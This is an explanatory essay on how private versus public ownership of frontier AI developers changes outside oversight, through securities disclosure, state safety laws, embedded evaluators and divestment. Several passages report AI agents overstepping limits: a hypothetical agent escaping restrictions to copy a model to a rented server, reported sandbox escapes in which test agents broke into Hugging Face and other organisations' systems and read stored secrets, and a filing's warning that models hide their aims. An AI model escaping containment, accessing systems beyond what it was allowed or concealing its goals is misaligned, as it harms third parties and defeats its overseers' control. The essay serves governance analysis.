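# Which outside governance levers disappear when frontier AI developers stay privately held

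## Forms of ownership and what counts as an outside lever

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Training takes enormous amounts of computing equipment, which developers have paid for in different ways. Some sell shares to the public on a stock exchange. Others raise money from venture capital funds, or from large technology companies that also supply them with chips and data centres. Investors usually get more than a claim on future profits. Depending on the terms, they may also get information, a vote, a seat on the board or grounds to sue.

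Until 2026, three of the best-known specialist developers (OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI) were privately held, meaning their shares did not trade on an exchange. Privately held companies can be very large. Investors had put more than $180 billion into OpenAI by September 2026, according to Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*. In May 2026, Anthropic raised $65 billion from private investors at a valuation of $965 billion. Then, within six months, Anthropic and SpaceX, the rocket company that had bought xAI, held initial public offerings (IPOs), in which a company first sells its shares to the public. OpenAI prepared the paperwork for an IPO but decided to wait.

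One worry about a developer that delays going public is that it avoids outside checks that a listing would impose. Whether this worry is justified depends on what those checks are, who can use them, and whether they affect safety decisions.

### What an outside lever is

An outside lever is a power that someone outside management can use to change a company's decision or to make the company worse off for it. Each lever has four parts: who holds it, what the holder must know to use it, what the holder can then do, and what the company loses as a result.

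A pension fund that owns shares in a listed company holds a lever it can use against a director who ignored a safety warning. It can vote against the director at the annual meeting and ask other shareholders to do the same. To do so, it has to know about the warning and that the director ignored it. If enough shareholders agree, the director loses the seat, unless a founder controls most of the votes and keeps the director in place, in which case the company suffers some embarrassment at most.

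A power can exist formally and still lack one of these parts. An early investor in a private company might have a contractual right to block certain transactions but never hear about the incident that would have given a reason to use it. Buyers of Anthropic's public shares have the opposite problem. They can read hundreds of pages about the company, but Anthropic warned in its filing that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a shareholder vote (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

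The definition includes employees who are not managers, nonprofits that appoint a company's directors, and strategic investors, which are investors that are also the company's suppliers, customers or rivals. Customers who cancel subscriptions and legislators who write safety rules for every developer can also influence a company, but they can do so whether or not its shares are publicly traded. They matter here only where ownership changes what they know or can do.

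### Listing and legal purpose are separate questions

Whether a company's shares trade on an exchange is a separate question from what the company is legally for and who controls it, though discussions of AI companies often merge the two. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public, describes the company as a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and a stated purpose, the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI". A trust with no financial stake in the company elects most of the board. This structure was in place when Anthropic listed. OpenAI is also a public benefit corporation, but its shares do not trade.

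The four forms of ownership compared below overlap, and a single company can combine several of them or move between them. Whether a company is listed or venture-backed determines who can buy its shares. A profit cap limits what investors can earn, and benefit-corporation status defines what directors owe and to whom.

**A listed company** sells shares that anyone can buy and resell on an exchange. It must report regularly to a securities regulator, and its shareholders usually vote on directors. Many technology companies, however, issue multi-class shares, some of which carry more votes than the ones the public can buy.

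**A company under venture and strategic ownership** raises money by negotiating with investors, who get whatever rights they bargain for. These investors are fewer than a public company's and often much larger. Their interests may also differ. A venture fund mainly wants the company to become valuable, while a strategic investor may care as much about selling it chips or getting its models.

**A capped-profit company under a nonprofit** limits investors' returns to a fixed multiple of their investment. Anything beyond that goes to the nonprofit, which also controls the company. OpenAI adopted this form in 2019 and gave it up when it reorganised in 2025. The form is still worth studying because it went through a public crisis and because the nonprofit kept control after the caps were removed.

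**A public benefit corporation** is a for-profit company with the balancing duty that Anthropic described. It can be private or publicly listed, with or without founder control. The duty defines what directors must weigh, but separate legal rules determine who can hold them accountable for weighing it badly.

### Who stood where in December 2026

| Developer | Do the shares trade? | Legal purpose and control |
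|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, Meta | Yes | Ordinary corporations; founders hold most of the votes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Ordinary corporation; one vote per share |
| SpaceX, including xAI | Yes, since 12 June 2026 | Ordinary corporation; Elon Musk holds 82.4% of the votes |
| Anthropic | Yes, since 19 November 2026 | Public benefit corporation; a trust elects most directors, and founders cast 50.1% of the votes on other matters |
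| OpenAI | No | Public benefit corporation under a nonprofit's control |

SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX Shares Close 19% Higher After Historic $75 Billion IPO* (2026). The evening before its shares began trading, SpaceX sold about 555.6 million of them at $135 each. The sale raised $75 billion, more than any earlier IPO, and valued the company at $1.77 trillion. The underwriting banks also had an option to buy a further 83.3 million shares, worth about $11.2 billion (SiliconANGLE, 2026), which probably explains why later reports put the total raised nearer $85 billion.

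Anthropic's offering was larger, and news reports give two figures for it. On 18 November, the company priced 980 million shares at $83 each, or about $81.3 billion in total (Anthropic, 2026). The banks then used their full option to buy another 147 million shares, which brought the total to about $93.5 billion when the sale closed two days later. Of that, $91.6 billion went to the company and the rest to existing shareholders who sold (Anthropic, 2026). Oreskovic (2026) reported in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* that the offer price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion.

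Alongside the public sale, Anthropic sold $26 billion of non-voting shares privately to seven companies: AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an affiliate of the chipmaker TSMC. Most of them make chips or run data centres, and Google and Microsoft also compete with Anthropic. These buyers supplied more than a fifth of the $119.5 billion raised in the two sales. A developer can evidently go public and still depend on strategic investors, so any contractual influence those investors have is not limited to privately held companies.

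The listed companies also differ in how much of their business is frontier AI. Someone who sells Alphabet shares over a safety failure at its AI laboratory also gives up a stake in its search and advertising businesses. SpaceX's shareholders own a rocket and satellite business as well as xAI. Anthropic is the only company in the table whose public shareholders hold a stake in a frontier developer and little else, so it is the clearest case of what a listing changes.

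China has both listed and privately held developers. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu were listed long before they trained large models. Two AI specialists, Zhipu and MiniMax, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund, was private at the start of that year, as were Moonshot AI, the maker of the Kimi models, and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Several smaller Western developers were also private then, including Mistral in France and the American start-ups Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab.

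### Why OpenAI has waited

OpenAI announced on 8 June 2026 that it had confidentially filed draft IPO papers. A confidential filing lets the regulator's staff review a draft before the public can read it. In the same statement, reproduced in Associated Press' *‘We expect it to leak so we’re just announcing it’* (2026), OpenAI said a listing might be some way off because some things it wanted to do, which it did not name, were "likely easier as a private company".

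Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave staff a more specific reason that week. He wrote on Slack that progress on self-improving AI (systems that help build their own successors) could delay the listing, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's IPO slips as Altman tells staff to expect a public offering*. He suggested that such progress might bring unpredictable upheavals, and that OpenAI could have "good reasons to be a private company" while they lasted. He added that needing money for computing capacity could bring the listing forward.

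OpenAI had commercial reasons to delay its listing. Later in June, *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) covered reports that Altman was holding out for a valuation of $1 trillion, when OpenAI's stood at $852 billion. *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (Dina, 2026) reported that the finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff in August that the company would list in 2027, or sooner if growth held up. By then, the article added, Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI on revenue and OpenAI's losses were widening.

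In September, Altman ruled out an IPO in 2026 on safety grounds, calling it "an ill-advised moment to go public". Garfinkle openly doubted this explanation, wondering whether fears about the future are easier to discuss than present problems. The suspicion is fair, though Altman had raised self-improving AI three months earlier, before September's public alarm made safety a convenient explanation. Both safety concerns and present problems may have been real reasons, and how much each counted cannot be determined from public remarks. In the latest statement on timing, in early November, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company expected to be ready for an IPO in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*).

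Altman's fuller explanation conflated the two questions about ownership. He said in an interview that OpenAI had put up with its complicated structure for moments like this one, because it needed to make decisions "not obviously in the interest of our business and our shareholders" (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). That is an argument for nonprofit control and a public-benefit purpose, and a company could keep both after listing. It supports staying private only if public shareholders would press harder for profit than OpenAI's existing shareholders, who have $180 billion at stake and presumably also want their money back.

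Anthropic's case fits awkwardly with Altman's argument. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the filing as putting self-improving AI at the centre of Anthropic's business plan, and Anthropic listed within weeks of publishing the filing. A developer can evidently pursue self-improving AI while selling shares to the public. It is less clear whether the developer can slow down as freely after listing.

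OpenAI's June statement has two plausible readings. It may mean that a private company can more easily delay a profitable model for safety reasons, because no public shareholders will punish it, or that it can more easily go ahead with something risky, because fewer people will know.

### The claim under test

The worry about private developers can be set out as an argument with four premises:

1. Listing a company's shares gives people outside it certain levers.
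2. Those people can use the levers to change decisions about safety, as well as decisions about money.
3. A developer that stays private keeps the levers out of their hands.
4. Nothing of similar force takes the levers' place.

If all four hold, a frontier developer that stays private escapes an outside check on its safety decisions. If any one fails, that conclusion no longer follows, though a weaker version might still hold for some levers.

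Hardly anyone disputes that a public listing creates outside levers. Friar told the Associated Press that once a company is public, "people are checking your balance sheet" and the regulator is governing it. But a balance sheet contains little about how a model behaved in testing, so her remark doesn't support the claim that these levers affect safety. Founder control also weakens that claim, because at both SpaceX and Anthropic the people who ran the company before the listing can outvote the public shareholders.

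Private ownership also removes less than the third premise suggests. Axios' *OpenAI files paperwork for an IPO* reported that in June OpenAI was arranging a tender offer, an organised sale of existing holders' shares that leaves the company private. Shareholders can therefore sell, though the company has a large say in the dates and terms. Investors' contracts, a controlling nonprofit and an independent trust are candidates to replace the levers that a listing would provide. Two of the three can certainly exist at a listed company, since Anthropic has both strategic investors and a trust. They make up for a missing listing only if they do more at a private company than they would at the same company once listed.

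The argument also assumes that outside pressure pushes companies towards safety. Altman argues for waiting on the opposite assumption, that shareholders want things that conflict with the company's mission. If some outsiders can use a lever to force a company to delay a dangerous model, others may be able to use it to force an early release.

### Two developers and one incident

To isolate the effect of ownership, imagine two frontier developers with identical models, staff, revenue and cash. Both are ordinary corporations with one vote per share and no controlling founder. One is listed and has many thousands of shareholders. The other is private and belongs to its employees, about forty funds and a cloud company that also runs its data centres.

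Each company learns of an identical incident on the same morning. During an internal test, an AI agent got around its restrictions, copied part of the company's model to a rented server and ran there for six days before an engineer noticed. The agent harmed nobody, and nobody outside the company knows about it. The engineers want to delay the next model for three months while they find out what went wrong, which would cost about $4 billion in sales. Management at each company has to decide whether to delay and whom to tell.

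Safety laws apply to both developers equally, so any difference in what happens next must come from ownership. The definition leads to four questions about each lever: who outside the company finds out, how soon, what they can do about it, and whether the consequences for management are serious enough to weigh against $4 billion. Later sections change one feature at a time, for instance by giving a founder most of the votes or putting a nonprofit in charge.

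Real developers are never this well matched, because companies choose when to list. OpenAI put off its offering while a rival was growing faster, so if OpenAI now handles an incident differently from Anthropic, the cause could be its weaker finances rather than its private ownership. Comparing Anthropic before and after it listed in November 2026 avoids that problem, but by early December its shares had traded for barely two weeks.

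## What a listed developer must disclose and what a private one can withhold

Most outside levers depend on information, because shareholders cannot vote, sell or sue over an event they do not know about. US securities law requires listed companies to publish much about their money, contracts and ownership, and lets private companies withhold nearly all of it. The law does much less to reveal what happens inside a laboratory. When AI models broke out of test environments in 2026, the public found out mainly because a victim noticed, a rival went looking and outside evaluators checked.

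### What US law requires of a listed company

Before a company sells shares to the public, it has to file a registration statement, such as Anthropic's S-1, with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The main part is the prospectus, which describes the business, its risks, its large contracts and lawsuits, and how it plans to use the money it raises. The company also has to include independently audited accounts, the pay of its top executives, and its related-party transactions, which are those worth more than $120,000 between the company and its directors, executives, large shareholders or their families.

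Companies can do much of this work confidentially. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had sent the SEC a confidential draft, and the public first saw the document on 26 October. The company did not have to publish it until 15 days before it began pitching to investors. OpenAI has no deadline for publishing its own confidential draft.

Once a company has listed, it files four main kinds of report:

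- **An annual report** (Form 10-K), with audited accounts, due 60 to 90 days after the end of the year.
- **Quarterly reports** (Form 10-Q), with unaudited accounts, due within 40 to 45 days.
- **Current reports** (Form 8-K), due within four business days of certain events. These include signing a major contract outside the ordinary course of business, losing a director, changing auditors and, under a rule from 2023, suffering a material cybersecurity incident.
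- **A proxy statement** before the annual shareholder meeting, which updates the information on pay and related-party dealings.

Large companies have the shortest deadlines for filing annual reports, but only after a year of reporting. Anthropic is worth about $1.5 trillion, but on the cover of its prospectus it ticked the box for the category with the longest deadline, so it should have until the end of March 2027 to file its first annual report.

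Many of these duties depend on whether something is "material". US courts treat information as material if a reasonable investor would very likely consider it important. For uncertain events, they consider both the probability and the size of the effect. A listed company must provide the information required on the forms, and it must not leave out facts if doing so would make its other statements misleading. It can be sued for breaching these duties. It has no general duty to publish every material fact as soon as it learns it.

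In the imaginary case, a listed developer's agent copied part of a model to a rented server. The 8-K list has no entry for an AI model that escapes its controls. The cybersecurity entry comes closest, since the agent got around restrictions on the company's own systems, but it applies only if managers conclude that the incident was material. They could reasonably argue that it wasn't, because the agent harmed nobody.

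How managers respond also affects what they have to disclose. If they delay the next model, sales will fall about $4 billion short of what was expected and they will probably have to explain why, whereas releasing it on time leaves no shortfall to explain. A company that reacts cautiously therefore has to disclose more, at least until a later incident does visible damage.

### How a very large company avoids reporting

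A private company does not have to file these reports unless enough people hold its shares. Under Section 12(g) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, a company with more than $10 million in assets must register with the SEC once a class of its shares has 2,000 holders of record, or 500 who are not accredited investors (broadly, people and institutions above set levels of wealth or income). It must then file the same annual, quarterly and current reports as a listed company, even if its shares never trade on an exchange.

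Before 2012, the limit was much tighter. A company had to register once it had 500 holders of any kind, including employees who owned shares. Google came up against that limit before it listed in 2004, and so did Facebook before it listed in 2012. Both would soon have had to make public disclosures anyway, so they had less reason to stay unlisted. The JOBS Act of 2012 raised the limit and excluded employees who had received their shares as pay from the count.

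The exemption for employees probably matters more to AI developers than the higher limit. A holder of record is a name on the company's own books, so a fund normally counts once however many people have money in it. The imaginary private developer is owned by its employees, about forty funds and a cloud company. The employees don't count, however many there are, so it has about 41 holders of record against a limit of 2,000. It could become one of the most valuable companies in the world without getting near that limit.

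An outsider who buys an employee's shares does count toward the reporting threshold, which gives companies a reason to control these sales. A tender offer like the one OpenAI was arranging in June lets many employees sell their shares to a few approved buyers. OpenAI has thousands of employees, many with equity, so under the old rule it would probably have had to start reporting by now.

Investors in private companies usually negotiate for access to the accounts, and an SEC rule requires a company that pays employees more than $10 million in shares over a year to give those employees financial statements. Recipients generally have to keep them confidential. Britain, by contrast, makes private companies file accounts on a public register, so journalists could follow DeepMind's losses after Google bought it.

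### The SEC's proposal to cut reporting

The SEC proposed in 2026 to let listed companies report results twice a year instead of four times. Investors objected in unusual numbers. Keep It Quarterly's *200,000 Said No. The SEC Chairman Calls It a 'Misunderstanding.'* (2026) reports more than 200,000 public comments, 99% of them opposed. Keep It Quarterly is a campaign group that asked people to comment, so the percentage is a poor guide to general opinion.

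The Investment Adviser Association, the CFP Board and the CFA Institute also warned of wider information gaps and higher costs, as Almazora reported in *SEC's quarterly reporting retreat meets an investor revolt* (2026). The SEC had tried half-yearly reports before and given them up, which Persson cited as a reason against the plan in *The SEC tried semiannual reporting before; here's why it went back* (2026). In late November, with the plan still pending, four Wharton accounting scholars argued that the SEC had overstated the proposal's benefits and understated its harms (Knowledge at Wharton, *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?*, 2026).

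An AI developer's revenue can change a lot in three months. Anthropic's rose from about $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $11.6 billion in the second. A half-yearly report would have shown only the total, $16.3 billion. The proposal for half-yearly reporting would still require developers to report major events promptly, but it would narrow the gap between what listed and private developers publish about their finances.

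### Anthropic before and after its prospectus

Outsiders guessed at Anthropic's numbers for months before it published them, so their guesses can be checked. In June, PitchBook (2026), which sells data on private companies, scored Anthropic on five measures and noted that three of them depended on "disclosures that do not yet exist". Analysts had to work from leaks and announcements. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, which tried to reconstruct the filing before it was public, used revenue figures that investors had received and The Wall Street Journal had reported.

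Estimates of Anthropic's compute commitments, its promises to pay for chips and data centres, varied far more. *Anthropic IPO Preview* (AllMind, 2026) put the commitments Anthropic itself had announced at more than $180 billion. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cited an estimate by The Information of up to $517 billion. The prospectus gave an even higher figure, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026).

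| | Before the prospectus | In the prospectus |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, January to March 2026 | $4.8 billion (leaked) | About $4.7 billion |
| Revenue, April to June 2026 | $10.9 billion (leaked forecast) | $11.6 billion |
| Compute commitments | $180 billion (announcements) to $517 billion (press estimate) | $630 billion across seven contracts |

The leaked revenue figures were nearly right, but the compute commitments in company announcements added up to less than a third of the actual total. One possible reason is that a company raising money shows its sales figures to many potential investors but its supplier contracts to only a few. If that is typical, a private developer can easily hide its obligations but not its revenue.

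The total depends on which contracts are included. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, counted at least $475 billion for cloud services and up to $750 billion with chip leases, while Mowshowitz put the total at about $800 billion. Tully's breakdown is most useful for judging pressure on the company. Anthropic cannot cancel about 70% of the $630 billion, so it owes roughly $441 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, but many of its customers can cut their spending at short notice. Anthropic told investors that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet these commitments.

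Those contract figures matter for safety because they help outsiders work out whether Anthropic could afford to hold back a model for three months. Outsiders can now compare the lost sales with the bills Anthropic would still have to pay, and compare those bills with the $122 billion in cash and short-term investments it held before it listed. Nobody outside OpenAI and its investors can do the same calculation properly for OpenAI.

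The prospectus also described how Anthropic divides control among its founders, a trust and its shareholders, and it included about 94 pages on risks. Anthropic told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026). It warned that its models do a growing share of its research, including safety research, and that misaligned behaviour (models acting against their developers' intentions) could undermine that work. It added that the models have become better at hiding their aims and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". It also acknowledged that models might improve too fast for it to put adequate safety measures in place (Associated Press, *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI*, 2026).

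Mowshowitz thought that Anthropic had played down the danger by mentioning existential risk only briefly and treating most alignment problems as ordinary engineering. His complaint is compatible with Nolan's observation that companies rarely warn in a prospectus that their product might threaten humanity. But readers can't learn from a general warning how often models hid their aims in tests, or how much worse Anthropic's measurements have become. Anthropic had also said much of this publicly while it was private.

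### What SpaceX's prospectus showed about xAI and Anthropic

SpaceX's prospectus, published in May 2026, gave the first audited public figures for the company since it absorbed xAI. Its AI division lost $6.4 billion in 2025 and $2.5 billion in the first three months of 2026, according to Morningstar's *SpaceX’s IPO filing*. SpaceX as a whole lost less in 2025, $4.9 billion. The filing also showed that Musk held 85.1% of the votes before the public sale (Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026)).

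The filing also showed that Anthropic, a competitor that was still private, had agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity. Inter Capital, citing the same filing, reported that the contract ran to May 2029 and that either side could leave with 90 days' notice. Investors therefore learned about one of Anthropic's largest obligations five months before Anthropic published its own accounts, because SpaceX was going public.

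A listed company's filings show less about its frontier AI work when that work is a small part of the business. Alphabet reports the cost of developing its general AI models together with other central expenses, and its US filings don't include separate accounts for Google DeepMind. An Alphabet shareholder may know less about Google DeepMind's finances than an Anthropic shareholder knows about Anthropic's.

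### Working out a private developer's results from its investors' accounts

A listed company that owns part of a private one has to include the investment in its own accounts. For its stake in OpenAI, Microsoft has used the equity method, which US accounting rules require when an investor has significant influence over a company but does not control it. Each quarter, the investor records its share of the company's profit or loss. Dividing the recorded loss by the size of the stake gives a rough estimate of the whole loss:

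OpenAI's loss ≈ loss recorded by Microsoft ÷ Microsoft's share of OpenAI

For the quarter to September 2025, Microsoft reported that its investment in OpenAI had reduced its net income by $3.1 billion. In late October, it announced that it owned about 27% of OpenAI. Dividing the $3.1 billion by that share gives a quarterly loss for OpenAI of about $11.5 billion, a figure the press repeated widely.

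Both numbers need adjusting. The $3.1 billion was Microsoft's loss after its own tax saving, and the pre-tax figure was about $4.1 billion. The 27% stake came from a reorganisation after the quarter ended. Microsoft had put its earlier stake at 32.5%, excluding OpenAI's most recent funding rounds. Based on the pre-tax figure, OpenAI lost about $12.6 billion if Microsoft's share was 32.5%, or about $15.2 billion if it was 27%. The true share during the quarter may have been between those two percentages or outside that range, because OpenAI's investors then divided profits under a complicated formula.

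The method failed one quarter later, when the reorganisation produced a large accounting gain on Microsoft's stake that hid its share of OpenAI's losses. Microsoft reported that OpenAI had added $7.6 billion to Microsoft's net income, which by the same division would mean that OpenAI had earned about $28 billion in three months. Even a correct estimate of the loss might mislead. Anthropic lost $80 billion in the first half of 2026 under standard accounting rules, mostly because its rising value increased the recorded cost of its convertible notes, which are debt that turns into shares. Its operations brought in $3.9 billion of cash over the same six months.

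Amazon's accounts revealed less about Anthropic. Amazon reported a pre-tax gain of $9.5 billion on its Anthropic investment for the quarter to September 2025, after Anthropic had raised money at a higher valuation. Because Amazon held notes and non-voting shares, it recorded changes in their value and did not have to report a share of Anthropic's losses. The gain reflected a rise in valuation that Anthropic had already announced.

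The terms of an investment in a private developer affect how much the public can learn from the investor's accounts. A developer can keep its results out of large investors' accounts by selling them non-voting shares, but may not be able to if it gives an investor real influence. Either way, the accounts contain nothing about how a model behaved in testing.

### Twitter after its buyout

Twitter stopped publishing quarterly reports after Elon Musk bought it for $44 billion in October 2022 and took it off the stock exchange. Its last report showed quarterly revenue of about $1.18 billion. For more than three years afterwards, outsiders relied on remarks by Musk, leaks from lenders and the accounts of funds that still held shares. Fidelity, whose mutual funds have to publish the value of their holdings, had marked its stake down by nearly 80% by August 2024.

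Reliable financial figures for X (formerly Twitter) became public again only because the business became part of a company that wanted to list its shares. Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026) reported that the unit combining X and xAI had revenue of $818 million in the first quarter of 2026, about a third less than Twitter alone had in its last quarter before the buyout.

Twitter also cut back on disclosures that securities law had never required. It had regularly reported on the posts it removed and the requests it received from governments, but under Musk it published no full report until September 2024. The change of owner may explain this better than the loss of the listing, since Musk also dismissed most of the staff. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to publish content moderation reports whether or not they are listed, and X had to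 produce its first in 2023, while it was private.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their incidents

In July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability, some of OpenAI's models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself. It disclosed the attack publicly on 16 July, before OpenAI had connected the attack to its own testing, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible.

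OpenAI published a fuller account on 26 August. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that staff had seen agents reaching the internet without permission a month before a monitoring alert on 27 June, and that they had let the test continue after the alert. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had examined the incident at the same time and found that about 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face, rather than the one or two suggested by earlier accounts (Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026)).

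OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to start a search for incidents on 23 July. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the search covered 141,006 test runs and found three cases in which Anthropic's models had gained access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic told the organisations on 27 July and published its account three days later. The two it had reached by then had not noticed anything.

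Anthropic later disclosed a fourth case, from January. Its first search had missed the records, and Anthropic found them in August while gathering material to share with METR.

OpenAI and Anthropic had different reasons to disclose their incidents. Hugging Face had already made the attack public, so by staying silent OpenAI would have risked someone else tracing it to them. Nobody outside Anthropic and its testing partner seems to have known about Anthropic's cases, so it could probably have stayed quiet. But it also had something to gain from disclosure, since it used the same post to explain why its incidents were less serious than OpenAI's.

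Ownership explains little of this. Both companies were private and had submitted confidential draft prospectuses to the SEC. Meta, a listed company, also acknowledged that its models had hacked real systems during testing, but Axios reported that the acknowledgment came in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack. If Meta already knew about its incidents, its duties as a listed company had not led it to disclose them sooner.

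OpenAI's agents had also gained administrator access to part of its own cloud systems and read 956 stored secrets. If OpenAI had been listed in July, the SEC's cybersecurity rule might have applied, provided managers had judged the breach material. The rule would have fitted Anthropic's cases less well, because its tests ran on separate infrastructure and the damage was to other organisations. Investors in a listed developer might therefore hear promptly about an agent stealing the developer's passwords, but hear nothing if it stole another organisation's.

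### Investor risk and public risk

Investors mostly ask about returns. PitchBook, for example, scored Anthropic on five measures: capital efficiency, revenue quality, independence in computing, governance options and the durability of its competitive advantages. None measured safety, so an analyst could score Anthropic highly on all five without knowing whether it could control its next model.

Investors and the public want much of the same information about risks that would badly hurt a developer. A serious AI accident could destroy much of the developer's value, so investors should want to know how likely one is. Anthropic's warnings about misaligned models suggest that its lawyers took the same view.

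Investors' concerns overlap with the public's only as far as the company pays for the harm. Shareholders can lose only what they have invested, so for investors in a company worth $1.5 trillion, a disaster costing the world $10 trillion is financially no worse than one that just bankrupts the company. Anthropic told investors that losses from a catastrophic incident might exceed what the whole insurance industry could cover, which is roughly the scale at which this difference matters. Smaller harms can also go unreported, because a break-in at an unrelated company may cost a huge developer so little that its accountants can reasonably call it immaterial.

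So investor disclosure is weak at revealing safety problems but better at showing why a company might ignore them. Anthropic's compute commitments illustrate the value of disclosure better than the 94 pages of risks do.

### State laws that apply to private developers too

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require large AI developers to disclose safety information, whether or not they are listed. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) called this kind of mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

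California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks. They must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury.

The definition of an incident is narrow. O'Melveny, a law firm, lists four kinds. Two count only if they cause death or injury: the theft or leak of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and the loss of control of a model. The other two are harm from a catastrophic risk and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. The law also excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running, according to KQED. A state official told a hearing in August that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, Mission Local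 reported.

The hypothetical agent on the rented server would probably also fall outside California's law, since it hurt nobody and escaped during a test. If so, neither the listed developer nor the private one would have to report the incident to the state, and the listed one might not have to tell its investors either.

Even incidents that meet the threshold may stay out of public view. The state can share reports with legislators and other agencies, but from 2027 the public will get only a yearly summary without company names, according to Goodwin (2025). A pension fund could not learn from that summary which director to vote against. Developers also send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in using their own models internally, and the law requires officials to restrict access to reports on that subject, according to the text published by CounselStack.

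The July attack prompted calls to strengthen the law. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote it, argued that California's governor should have signed his earlier, broader bill (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI itself asked California to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Ziosi (2026, *Trust but Verify*) concluded that California needs to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

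New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, shortens the deadline for reporting critical incidents to 72 hours. It covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 will require large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, the first such requirement in any state, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

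State governments can also demand documents from private companies when they investigate. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena over the Hugging Face attack in August, and other states asked it to preserve records, Axios reported. But investigators usually have to hear about an incident before they can ask about it, and they learned of this one through Hugging Face.

### Evaluators inside the companies

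In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to give outside evaluators the kind of access their own employees have. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that six METR staff had received this access at Anthropic. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) said that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would work inside OpenAI. Each has an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

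This kind of access can reveal facts that neither investors nor state officials would get. METR's review of the July attack had already changed the public's understanding of its size, and preparing records for METR led Anthropic to discover its fourth incident. An evaluator working inside either of the two imaginary developers might hear about the agent on the rented server within days, whether the company was listed or private.

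Evaluators have little power to act on what they find. Rosenbacke and colleagues observed that outsiders at most laboratories can ask questions, give warnings or publish, but cannot stop anything. Publication can still prompt others to act, and a developer's ownership affects how easily its shareholders can respond. A damaging METR report on Anthropic would reach thousands of shareholders who could sell the same day, while one on OpenAI would reach a smaller group whose shares are harder to sell.

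The companies also agreed to this access voluntarily. Anthropic did so five weeks before it listed, and OpenAI did so while private, so a listing was not necessary. Nor would a listing protect the access, because US securities law doesn't require a listed developer to let safety evaluators in. Illinois's audits will be compulsory, but they do not begin until 2028.

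## Selling shares, refusing to invest, and what divestment research shows

Anthropic's shareholders can respond to bad news by selling within minutes. Economists use the term "exit" for influencing a company by selling its shares or refusing to fund it, and "voice" for influencing it as an owner, for example by voting. Exit seems to be the lever that private developers escape most completely, because the public has no shares in them to sell. The best-known studies of divestment, which means selling shares for moral or political reasons, suggest that it has little effect even on listed companies.

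### Selling, refusing and shaming

Campaigners use the word "divestment" for three acts that affect a company in different ways.

When an investor sells existing shares, the buyer pays the investor, and the company's cash stays the same. A pension fund that sells $1 billion of Anthropic shares, for example, receives $1 billion from the buyers. The sale affects Anthropic only if it lowers the share price or transfers the shares to owners who want something different.

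An investor who declines to buy new shares withholds money from the company, whether it is listed or private. Most of the money from Anthropic's public offering went to the company, so anyone who turned down those shares was refusing to fund it. Since then, people who buy Anthropic shares on the exchange have mostly been paying other investors.

Public stigma can affect a company without moving any money. A university that sells $2 million of shares has no measurable effect on a trillion-dollar company's finances, but its announcement might influence legislators or people choosing where to work. Frontier developers compete for a small number of researchers who can easily find jobs elsewhere, so stigma might hurt them more through hiring than through finance. Private companies can be stigmatized too, but outsiders have fewer chances to do it. A pension fund can publicly sell a listed company's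 shares, while an investor invited into a private funding round has usually promised to keep the talks confidential.

### How selling could raise the cost of capital

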